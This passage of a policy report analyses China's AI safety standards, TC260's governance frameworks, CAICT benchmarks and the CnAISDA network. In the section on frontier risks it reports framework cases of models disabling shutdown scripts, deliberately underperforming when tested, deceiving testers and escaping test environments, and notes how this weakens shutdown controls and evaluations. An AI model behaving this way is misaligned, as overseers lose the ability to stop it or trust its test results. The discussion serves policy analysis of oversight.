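Both versions have force because Article 17 of the CAC's 2023 measures requires a security assessment without describing it. In 2024, SESEC described that year's version, TC260-003, as a clear standard for the assessment. The document directs providers to assess their services by its methods and to submit the resulting report when they file.

The report marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for checking legality must all sign the report. These signatures make it harder for senior managers to say later that they didn't know about a problem.

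A company may depart from a requirement if it proves that another measure is equally safe. It may also admit that it has fallen short and explain how it will improve. Overall, a service can meet the requirements fully, partially or not at all, but the document doesn't specify which result should lead to a refusal, so the CAC decides. Although the text is "voluntary", a company that departs from it has to argue its case to the agency that controls its launch, so most companies will find it easier to comply.

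The 2025 standard keeps this connection. Its introduction lists filing and registration among its purposes, and its scope makes it a reference for regulators and outside testers. Because the appendix gives a method and an expected result for nearly every requirement, officials in different provinces should now reach similar conclusions more often than in 2024.

Developers face less pressure after clearance. Both versions require a developer to have a procedure for reassessing its model after an important update, but the assessment is internal, and neither version requires the developer to send the result to the CAC. CSET's translators also question how far authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the final standard when Chinese companies compete so hard and replace models so quickly.

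### Who writes the text

Companies make up 17 of the 35 drafting organisations listed in TC260-003 and 23 of the 41 listed in GB/T 45654-2025. The rest are universities, research institutes and state bodies, including CNCERT and the police ministry's Third Research Institute. CESI is first on both lists.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group and iFlytek helped to write both versions. Zhipu is listed as a drafter of only the first, and DeepSeek of only the second. Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot are listed for neither, so some leading developers have to follow a text that their competitors helped to write. But the drafters change from project to project. ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, helped to write TC260's January 2026 draft guide on AI applications, together with two state banks and the information centres of several ministries.

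The group of people involved looks smaller than the lists of organisations suggest. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar behind one of the draft AI laws, is a named drafter of both versions. So is a Zhang Zhen, presumably the CNCERT official who is now a vice-chair of WG9.

Standards bodies have good reasons to include companies in drafting. Company engineers know how a model behaves in use, how reliably software can sort good answers from bad, and what a test costs. Officials working alone might set a threshold that no model could meet, or one that every model already meets. Companies that helped write a test may also be quicker to apply it.

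Companies that help draft a standard may write rules to suit themselves, either by keeping the requirements weak or by writing requirements that fit only their own products. The agent documents led by CESI illustrate the second risk. According to Ma, the software company Inspur said it had turned its experience with agents into clauses of the standard. It had also been among the first companies approved to try out the protocols. That experience may have improved the text, but it also gave Inspur a head start over companies that saw the clauses later.

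Comparing the two versions of the generative AI requirements gives some idea of whether company influence weakened them:

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term dangers, such as deception and help with weapons | Advice to pay attention, without tests | Nothing |
| Building on another company's model | The model must have cleared a filing | Nothing |
| Supply of chips and software | The developer must assess its security and stability | Nothing |
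| Users who keep entering illegal material | Action after three times in a row or five in a day | The provider chooses and announces the limit |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | Nothing | Regular inspection |
| Models that run on phones and other devices | Nothing specific | A security module, logs and updates |
| Methods of assessment | A short chapter | Detailed steps for each subject |

Some of the deletions would have pleased industry. Developers short of chips can't have welcomed the duty to assess whether supplies were stable, which TC260 added after the October 2023 draft and kept for only one version. But companies also ended up with new duties on backdoors and devices, and with much more to document, so the text was probably not written purely for their convenience.

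The passage on long-term dangers had no tests attached and put almost no burden on developers, so company pressure is not an obvious explanation for its removal, either. The drafters may have thought that a national standard should contain only things an assessor can check, and nobody had yet written such checks for deception or self-replication. If so, the passage could return once somebody writes usable tests. The public record doesn't settle the matter, because it shows which organisations took part but not what they asked for.

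### Labelling, where the standard is mandatory

China paired a regulation on labeling AI-generated content with a mandatory standard, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. The standard, GB 45438-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). It covers explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are data inside the file, with examples in the appendices.

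Labelling also began with a voluntary text, a practice guide that TC260 issued in 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the guide as a supporting document for the CAC's generative AI measures. Within about two years labelling had a mandatory standard, while the safety requirements for the same services had become only a recommended one.

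| | Safety requirements | Labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Early voluntary text | TC260-003, 2024 | TC260 practice guide, 2023 |
| National standard | GB/T 45654-2025, recommended | GB 45438-2025, mandatory |
| What makes companies comply | They need clearance from the CAC | A regulation and the standard's own legal force |
| Can a company use another method? | Yes under the 2024 text, if it proves the method equally safe | No |
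| When it applies | Mainly when a company files | Whenever a service generates content that needs a label |

The difference probably comes partly from what each standard covers. Labels work best if everybody uses the same ones, since a social media platform has to recognise files that another company's model produced. Safety tests can vary more between products, and developers need to update them as models change. A mandatory standard is harder to revise, so detailed question banks written into one could become obsolete before they could be updated.

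For AI companions, the regulation came before the standard. TC260 meant to write a mandatory standard alongside the rules, with basic and enhanced levels of requirements. At the spring meeting, participants were still arguing over how to prevent dependence on the product, how to let users delete what it remembers, and how finely to classify services. Once the CAC had finished the rules, the drafters had to rework the standard to match. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved in April 2027, according to SESEC. The rules have applied since July 2026, so companies will have had to follow them for at least nine months without a mandatory standard to explain them.

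### Other routes from voluntary to binding

A regulation can leave out details that only a standard will specify. The April 2026 rule on AI ethics reviews, for example, leaves much of the procedure open. CAICT and CESI have announced supporting standards on how to assess ethical risk, how review committees should work and which skills reviewers need. Officials who inspect a committee will probably use those standards, whatever their formal status.

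Standards also spread when other standards cite them. T/CSAC 023-2025, an association standard on generative AI services for minors, lists the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 as a normative reference, so a company that promises to follow the association standard also takes on the relevant parts of the national one. Later documents can also repeat single provisions. Under TC260-003, users should need no more than four clicks to stop a company from training on what they type. GB/T 45654-2025 repeats this limit, and so does a proposed guideline on personal information that TC260 discussed in spring 2026.

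Customers can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. This could matter for sales to the state, because one of WG9's new proposals deals with the security of large models in government use. If ministries bought only from suppliers that met the resulting standard, it would bind only companies that wanted those sales, and a frontier developer with enough private customers might not need them.

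All these routes depend on somebody else's power or money, and none of them necessarily reaches a model that its developer uses only internally.

### The mandatory standard for agents

The next important test is a mandatory national standard on agents, 《智能体应用安全基本要求》 (*Basic Requirements for the Security of Intelligent Agent Applications*). The CAC proposed it, and the state-owned operator China Mobile leads the drafting. As a large provider of phone and cloud services, China Mobile has practical knowledge of the environments where agents will run and a commercial interest in how strict the rules are.

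The standard would apply to agent applications on phones, computers, wearable devices or in the cloud, if they can use system or local tools to carry out tasks for a user. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design and development through distribution to daily operation. SESEC lists the main technical subjects:

- how the agent identifies itself
- which system permissions and tools it may use
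- what data it collects
- when a human must intervene in a high-risk operation
- protection of what goes into and comes out of the agent
- logs and continuous monitoring
- blocking of abnormal behaviour, and emergency shutdown

Several of these controls would help if an agent began deleting files or attacking other systems. But they control the application, and SESEC's list includes no test of whether the underlying model has dangerous skills. An agent with a well-designed emergency stop could still be very good at finding vulnerabilities, and a criminal using it could choose not to press the stop.

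The standard could still cover more than the CAC's filing does. A mandatory standard binds companies without their having to apply for anything, and this one would cover development as well as release. It is unclear whether it would apply to an agent that a laboratory uses only for its own research. Such an agent could fit the description, since it may run in the cloud and use tools for its users, even though those users are employees. The answer will depend largely on the final definition of an agent.

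That definition is already in dispute. Some participants in the spring meeting said the meaning of "intelligent agent" was unclear and the technology immature, and they worried that binding rules this early would hold back innovation. A narrow definition would address their concern but might exclude the internal systems that matter most for frontier risk.

The Standardization Administration of China approved the project in its notice *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), which puts it on the drafting plan with 28 other mandatory standards and requires those responsible to consult widely and keep strictly to schedule. Drafting was under way by September 2026, according to The Standard. TC260's spring agenda also lists a *Basic Specification for Agent Security* and *General Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Agent Application*, whose titles are easy to confuse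 with this project's.

SESEC gives no completion date for the agent standard. WG9 discussed a standard on AI companions at the same meeting, and that one is on course to be approved about a year later. At that pace, the agent standard could be ready in spring 2027. Companies had about six months to prepare for each of the generative AI requirements and the labelling standard. With a similar interval, the agent standard would take effect in late 2027. The argument over definitions makes a later date more likely than an earlier one.

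More such standards may follow. Under the May 2026 policy on agents, high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety would face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields would regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. Because the policy assigns risk by where people use an agent, a very capable general-purpose agent sold as an office assistant might count as low-risk, even if the same model could help somebody break into a power grid.

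## What the standards bodies say about frontier risks

Most of TC260's standards deal with content, data and permissions. Its fullest account of frontier risks is in a separate, voluntary series, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it has published every September since 2024. Each edition lists AI risks, pairs them with countermeasures and gives advice to developers, companies and users.

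### Three editions and their drafters

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework's stated purpose was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. The next two editions kept its basic plan of classifying risks, matching them with technical measures and adding governance measures such as laws, standards and monitoring.

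| Version | Released | Bodies named as leading or taking part | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Risks within the technology and risks from its use |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | TC260 and CNCERT, with others including Alibaba and Huawei | Wider effects on jobs and ethics, risk grading, open-weight models, principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, with others | Separate sections on agents, robots and cyberattack, and a risk management framework for agents |

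*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as the joint work of many of China's leading experts, under the CAC's guidance. CNCERT, the emergency response team, released it with TC260. The release notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the academy and the data centre but not CNCERT, which may still be among the 26 drafting organisations that OhmyNews counts. The academy and the data centre both belong to the CAC, so the regulator's own staff are at least as involved in the text as before.

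### Four frontier risks in three editions

| Risk | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | AI lowers the expertise that people need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Adds that terrorists could retrieve such knowledge through AI, and advises keeping it out of training data | The principles call for agreed guidelines on "catastrophic risks" |
| Cyberattack | AI helps people to find vulnerabilities and write malicious code | Remains among the risks of use | A section of its own, which includes attacks that an agent starts by itself |
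| Open-weight release | Flaws in a reused model can spread, but there is no discussion of open weights as such | Adds that criminals could more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy |
| Loss of control | A future danger, listed among ethical risks | Human control comes first among the principles for trustworthy AI | Adds reported cases of models deceiving testers and resisting shutdown |

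Version 2.0 refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably gives it some knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The text mentions retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. But one of the countermeasures, removing sensitive material from the training data, does little to address retrieval, because a model that never learned how to culture a pathogen can still find a paper on the subject and explain it to a novice.

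The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives more attention to cyberattack than to weapons. In the cyberattack section, TC260 says that human attackers can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, and predicts that defences based on fixed rules and known samples will fail against attacks that adapt. It also warns that an agent may break its rules, form an intention to attack and hack into other systems to complete a legitimate task, without anybody having asked it to. In serious cases, this could cause widespread incidents without warning, according to TC260.

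TC260 first addressed open weights in version 2.0, where it proposed assessing more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer call this response unsatisfying. In version 3.0, TC260 describes the problem more precisely, saying that a developer cannot recall weights or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards and users cannot adjust them. TC260 may sincerely regard both designs as flawed, but the comparison also suits China, whose leading companies publish weights while their American rivals mostly do not.

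China's framework changed most in its treatment of loss of control. In version 1.0, TC260 wrote about an AI that might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In version 3.0, it moved some of this behaviour into the section on defects in current models. TC260 describes models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* still summarised the framework in version 1.0's terms in September 2026, after version 3.0 had come out.

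A box in the text describes three kinds of case, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. TC260 names no company or model, so readers cannot check how often these things happened or how artificial the tests were.

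These cases cast doubt on some of TC260's earlier advice. Version 2.0 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but a model that can rewrite its shutdown script may be able to disable a control that depends on it. Testing is just as vulnerable to deliberate underperformance. If officials set a limit on a model's skill at cyberattack, a model that hides the skill will pass. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

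In the preface, TC260 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI and progress speeds up. It asks whether the pace and direction of development could go beyond what humans can foresee or control, and calls for vigilance. In the principles that follow, it calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). These two positions conflict when a model has to be delayed, and TC260 does not explain in the general principles which should prevail.

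### Agents, robots and risk grades

Version 3.0's three appendices cover risk grading, agents and trustworthy AI. In the Chinese text, the appendix on agents takes up nine pages, against three for grading and two for trustworthy AI. The advice on agents, which OhmyNews compares with personnel management, is that an organisation should give each agent an identity, grant it only the permissions it needs and require human approval for high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and remove any processes still running.

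Most of this is ordinary good practice in computer security, applied to AI agents. It could still reduce frontier risk, because an agent with few permissions can do less damage if it misbehaves. But it works only if the organisation deploying the agent wants to control it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to commit a crime is unlikely to limit its permissions.

The main text divides the risks of agents into four groups: stolen identities and excessive permissions, faulty reasoning or hijacked goals, compromised tools, and false or stolen memories. It also covers robots and other physical machines, which TC260 calls "embodied intelligence" (具身智能). Their risks include perception errors, physical accidents, harmful relationships with people, and failures among groups of machines. For example, a malfunctioning robot in an automated warehouse could cause others to fail.

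TC260 uses *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", for a single robot malfunctioning as well as for agents misbehaving. Elsewhere in the framework, it describes AI escaping human control altogether. Counting uses of the term would therefore exaggerate TC260's attention to frontier risk, as would counting uses of *anquan*.

Grading began in version 2.0, although OhmyNews presents it as new in version 3.0. Both versions grade risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 has five risk levels and leaves the detailed rules to each industry.

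This method works better for products than for frontier models. Suppose a bank uses a model in a chatbot for ten million customers, while the model's developer lets 50 researchers run the same model as an agent with access to company servers. The chatbot scores higher on scale and works in a sensitive industry, but the agent has far better opportunities to escape or attack other computers. An assessor could correct for this by giving the agent a high score for intelligence, but only if the other two factors could not cancel it out. Grading open weights is even harder, because nobody knows at release who will use them or for what.

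Version 3.0 also proposes regulatory sandboxes, controlled trials in which officials relax some rules so that companies can try new products. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes would have entry requirements for each field and conditions for exempting participants from liability. The exemption would give companies a reason to show officials an unfinished product, though a company that expects no trouble with the existing rules would gain little from joining.

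### From a list of risks to planned standards

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 released a draft *AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)*. The draft listed the existing and future standards needed to put the framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were finished within nine months. Labels help people recognise synthetic videos, but they have almost nothing to do with the four risks in the table above.

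TC260 drew up the system before it wrote about open-weight misuse in version 2.0 or gave agents and robots their own sections in version 3.0. Until its working group on AI safety, WG9, updates the list, the better evidence is in TC260's priorities for 2026, the agenda of its spring meetings and the guides on agents that it has published since. They give the following rough count of projects related to frontier risk:

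| Subject | Issued | In draft or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that misbehave or exceed their permissions | 1 (the July 2026 guidelines) | 5 (two practice guides, two standards on the spring agenda and the mandatory standard) |
| Risk grading | 0 | 1 |
| Help with weapons | 0 | 0 |
| A model's own skill at cyberattack | 0 | 0 |
| Release of open weights | 0 | 0 |

One document has appeared, six are on the way, and TC260 has apparently not addressed three of the five subjects. The count relies on titles and short descriptions, so it could miss a chapter on weapons in, for example, the general standard on guardrails that is also among the 2026 priorities. Some of the 16 proposals that WG9 discussed in May may also be relevant. But so much of the list concerns agents that a few missing items would probably not change the pattern.

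Agents are also the area where TC260 has done the most preparatory research. Its 90-page report of spring 2026 proposed eight standards, but each would still need a sponsor, a place on the national drafting plan and a finished text. If the standards took just over two years, as the generative AI requirements did, most would not take effect before mid-2028.

Standards bodies concentrate on agents because agents' behaviour is easier to test. An assessor can check whether an agent keeps logs, asks before deleting a file and stops when told to. But testing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon requires specialists, secret test questions and a decision about how much help is too much. A few Chinese organisations have tried to set such limits, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory in its risk framework.

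TC260 also issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. They sort incidents by type and into four levels of severity, the same number that China uses for emergencies in general. The guidelines are of little help with frontier risk because severity scales usually measure harm that has already happened or is about to. An early warning would be most useful when a laboratory discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, but at that stage the laboratory has no victims, leaked data or interrupted service to report.

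Lawyers have started to recommend the guidelines for agents too. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, a guide for companies, lists incidents such as leaked data, mistaken payments, damage to production systems and failures that spread from one agent to another. It warns that these need to be handled differently from traditional cybersecurity incidents.

The guide also shows how companies can turn general advice into working rules before any regulator does. It suggests four grades of agent, from one that only summarises documents to one that can make payments or change a production system. The two highest grades would need stricter approval and testing, and the company would normally keep a high-risk agent offline until it had fixed the problems found in testing. This scheme has a threshold, a test and a consequence, but it is only a law firm's suggestion, and the company would impose the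 consequence on itself.

### Do the frameworks foretell regulation?

Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 could preview China's next technical standards, and possibly its regulations. They compare it with the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They base their argument partly on TC260's record, including the labelling standards. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading, which also supports their view.

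They also argue that the framework is mainly for readers inside China. TC260 released it during the CAC's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China presented a different AI initiative. It also calls for industry regulators to adapt the grading system to their own fields. If Chinese ministries and companies are the intended readers, the document is more likely to reflect what officials plan to do.

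The case for version 3.0 is a little more mixed. TC260 again chose Cybersecurity Week for the release, but the foreign ministry cited it the next day when asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Xi Jinping was due in Washington later that month. A government can use the same text to guide its own officials and to reassure foreigners, so the citation weakens the inference but doesn't overturn it.

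The overlap in personnel supports Sheehan and Singer's view. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data centre, one of the two bodies named in the release notice, explained version 3.0 on state television. The same name appears among the drafters of TC260's January 2026 draft guide on the security of AI applications. People who work on both kinds of document will probably carry some ideas from one to the other.

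Law scholar Wen Yuheng expects the influence to be more direct. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he says version 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. If he is right, even before a standard exists, officials could ask a company why it ignored the advice on agents. He gives no example of this happening.

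The main objection is that listing a risk doesn't require anyone to act on it. TC260 can write that AI might help terrorists, and every developer can agree, without anyone changing a model. Developers have to act once there is a threshold, a test for whether a model has crossed it, and a consequence if it has. The generative AI requirements have all three for political content: a 90% pass mark, a question bank and the CAC's power to hold up a filing. The frameworks' passages on weapons have not led to any of the three.

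In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that experts in China and the United States largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". If so, a risk's inclusion in TC260's framework is only weak evidence that China prioritises it. Stronger evidence would be a budget or a test that covers the risk.

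One way to test the prediction is to compare what the frameworks covered with the rules that followed:

| Subject | What followed | Did the framework foretell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-generated content | A regulation and a mandatory standard, in force September 2025 | Hardly, because TC260 had issued a labelling guide in 2023, before the first framework |
| Emotional dependence on AI (version 2.0) | A CAC draft in December 2025 and binding rules in April 2026 | Yes, about three months before the draft |
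| Risks from agents (version 3.0) | A government policy in May 2026 and a mandatory standard in preparation | No, both began before version 3.0, although earlier versions discussed loss of control in general |
| Open-weight misuse (version 2.0) | A draft export control in October 2026, with automatic licences | Only loosely, since another ministry wrote it and the licence does not depend on a safety test |
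| Help with weapons (version 1.0) | A national standard in April 2025 that dropped the earlier advice on long-term dangers | Not so far, after more than two years |

The sample is small and hand-picked, but its one clear success concerns psychological harm, not a frontier risk. Labelling, the best-known example in the argument for the frameworks, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecaster in September 2024 could already have expected labelling rules from TC260's year-old guide.

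Version 2.0 also covers so many risks, nearly 30, that most new AI rules would match at least one of them. A useful forecast would indicate which risks officials will regulate first, and the three editions give few clues about that. Readers who remember the rules on AI companions but forget the listed risks that led to no rules will overestimate how well the frameworks predict regulation.

Even when a framework correctly forecasts binding rules, it may not have influenced them. The CAC guides the frameworks and also writes the rules. It published its draft on AI companions so soon after version 2.0 that it had probably already begun work on it. In that case, the framework reflected what the CAC was already planning, and the rules would have appeared without it. The framework would still give companies advance notice, but it would not show how much TC260 changes what developers do.

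The frameworks probably influence what rules contain more than whether they are made. Once officials decide to regulate agents, they need a vocabulary, a list of failures and some idea of reasonable precautions, and TC260 has supplied all of these. Officials could also use its descriptions of the risks involving weapons and open weights, but no Chinese authority has yet included a safety test in a binding rule on either.

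Officials involved in version 3.0 acknowledge that the tests are unfinished. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei says that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. Spot checks would fill a gap, because the current procedure relies heavily on companies' own reports. Neither official mentions testing whether models would help with weapons.

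The standard on risk grading should provide a better test of Sheehan and Singer's argument, because it comes directly from the frameworks and no older project explains it. TC260 invited drafters in September 2025 and still listed the subject as a priority in April 2026. If the finished standard ties the highest grade to particular abilities and requires developers to take some action before releasing a model with that grade, the frameworks will have led to a real control on frontier risk. The standard could just as easily sort applications into five levels and leave each industry to decide what the levels mean.

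## Industry associations, state-backed testers and the national safety network

TC260 has named dangers such as help with weapons but has not written tests for them. Several bodies with no legal power over developers have gone further. They collect safety pledges from companies and test models for resistance to shutdown or the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and two of them have proposed thresholds at which a developer should stop. Developers can ignore this work, so its influence depends largely on what they gain by cooperating.

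### The industry alliance and its pledges

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) connects the industry ministry, MIIT, with companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as part of CAICT, MIIT's research and testing institute. According to ChinAI, CAICT designs safety tests and the alliance helps recruit companies to take them. The two also run a website for safety pledges.

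As an association, the AIIA can also publish group standards. Concordia AI says the AIIA was working on "industry standards" for agents before the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through China. Only a ministry can formally issue an industry standard, so the AIIA was presumably drafting for MIIT or writing its own group standards.

Its pledges are better documented:

| Pledge | Signatories | What they promised | Evidence of compliance |
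|---|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | Safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency about models, and research on frontier safety | Few published test results |
| Restated commitments, July 2025 | Five more: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE | The first five promises unchanged, a broader sixth on frontier risks and misuse, and a new seventh on international exchange | Summaries of 43 common practices, mostly generic |
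| Agent commitments, February 2026 | 13 companies | Safety of AI agents, with no details in Concordia AI's account | Too little detail to judge |

The first set closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The alliance and CAICT issued a new version at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, under the national safety network, CnAISDA. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* compares the two versions. The sixth promise originally concerned research, with agents and robots as examples. The new wording adds preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, but it drops the examples and doesn't define "frontier". A company could probably claim to have kept this promise by testing whether its chatbot can be used for fraud.

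DeepSeek's status is unclear. AI Frontiers reports that it was conspicuously absent from the second round, but Concordia AI describes five companies joining the original 17, which would include DeepSeek. Both could be right if the website kept the earlier names and DeepSeek took no part in the relaunch.

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carry out the commitments. Concordia AI thinks the resulting summaries reveal little about any particular company. SemiAnalysis's low count of published safety results is weak evidence of broken promises, partly because the count starts in 2021, almost four years before the first pledge. The same review also found that, by mid-September 2026, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control, according to The Indian Express. That finding is more informative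 about the promise of transparency.

According to AI Frontiers in 2025, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance was patchy worldwide. Chinese developers may therefore be no worse than many others at keeping voluntary promises, though this does not make the promises more effective.

### What CAICT tests, and what it publishes

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the early version included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT's later results were narrower, with a May 2025 update that covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Its other main results that year were about the security of coding models.

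On 10 February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added three dimensions to the original ones. Concordia AI's account from that spring allows a comparison between the plan and the published results:

| Dimension | What it covers | Published results by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content, adversarial and application safety | The original subjects from 2024 | Several rounds, including hallucination and coding models |
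| Frontier safety | Self-awareness, deception, loss of control, and misuse in dangerous fields | None under the new benchmark |
| Scenario safety | Particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport | None under the new benchmark |
| Emerging applications | Agents and the platforms that run them | Agents on phones and other devices |

The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse an unsafe or malicious task. CAICT scheduled the next round of tests for June and July and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. Concordia AI found that the subjects announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and could not tell when CAICT would test the rest.

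CAICT's priorities may explain some of the gap. Its November 2025 report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It ranked a leak of user data from an industry chatbot higher, because such a leak is likely even though the harm is limited. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, since CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about it at WAIC that July. Three months after the report, "misuse in dangerous domains" appeared in the benchmark, which is a real change in what CAICT says it will test.

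#### The coding-model tests

CAICT's most useful published work on frontier risk is its July 2025 test of 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It gave them three kinds of task: writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and explaining code in words. It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, as well as misuse, such as writing malware. The misuse results were poor:

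- Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any modification.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks, which use special wording to get around safeguards.
- They resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time, so they failed to resist in 46.3% of cases.

CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

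A model that can write working attack code may still fail to carry out an attack. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested seven frontier models in PACEbench, a set of simulated networks with several computers and real defences. The models managed some attacks on a single weakness, did much worse on complex networks, and never got past defences such as a web application firewall. PACEbench concluded in late 2025 that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. This is compatible with CAICT's results, because CAICT measured how willingly a model helps, not what the help achieves against a defended target. Both sets of results are now dated, because the cyber skills of Chinese models have grown considerably since.

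#### What anonymous results do to a developer's incentives

CAICT named the three companies whose models it tested for coding, but didn't say which models received each rating. The two high-risk models could both be DeepSeek's, or both be among Alibaba's nine. A bank choosing a coding model would learn that the group as a whole was risky but not which models to avoid.

Anonymous ratings weaken the incentive to fix a high-risk model most for companies with few models in the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a high-risk rating drives away customers worth 20 million yuan and that fixing the model costs 5 million. If CAICT names the model, its developer should fix it. If the rating is anonymous and customers spread their distrust evenly over the 15 models, each model loses only about 1.3 million. A developer with two of the models would lose about 2.7 million and might reasonably leave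 the problem alone, while one with nine would lose 12 million and still have reason to fix it.

Anonymity may also encourage more companies to register, because a poor score cannot embarrass them publicly. Developers that receive their own scores privately can still act on them. Willingness to register matters less for open models, which CAICT can download and test without anyone's consent.

Certificates restore only half of the incentive, because a company can advertise one it earned but customers may never hear about one it failed to get. CAICT has occasionally named a model. For example, it and the payments company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive categories". They labelled this a content security risk, so the developer got public criticism for the kind of problem that the internet regulator, the CAC, already polices.

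### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association grew out of a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about advanced AI in the late 2010s, according to Singer and colleagues. The concern became more respectable in 2023, when senior Chinese figures took part in the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and in an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. After Britain and the United States founded their safety institutes, well-connected Chinese experts built a counterpart, which they launched in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. The experts included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

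The members fall into three groups:

- **Universities and academic institutes:** Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number the association uses, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- **Government-backed laboratories:** the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- **Institutes under MIIT:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

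Unlike the others, CCID had little previous connection with AI safety. It coordinates more than 20 industry bodies, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the "development" in the association's name.

At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, China's economic planner, said that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI identifies this as the first public confirmation of government support by an official. The statement is consistent with private accounts that place the association under the NDRC, but it does not show that the NDRC controls it.

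By forming a network, the government avoided choosing one institution as the national champion. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. But CnAISDA does not test models, and Zhao, writing for Tsinghua, calls it a platform for dialogue and cooperation. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the association could settle a disagreement between CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory about whether a model was dangerous.

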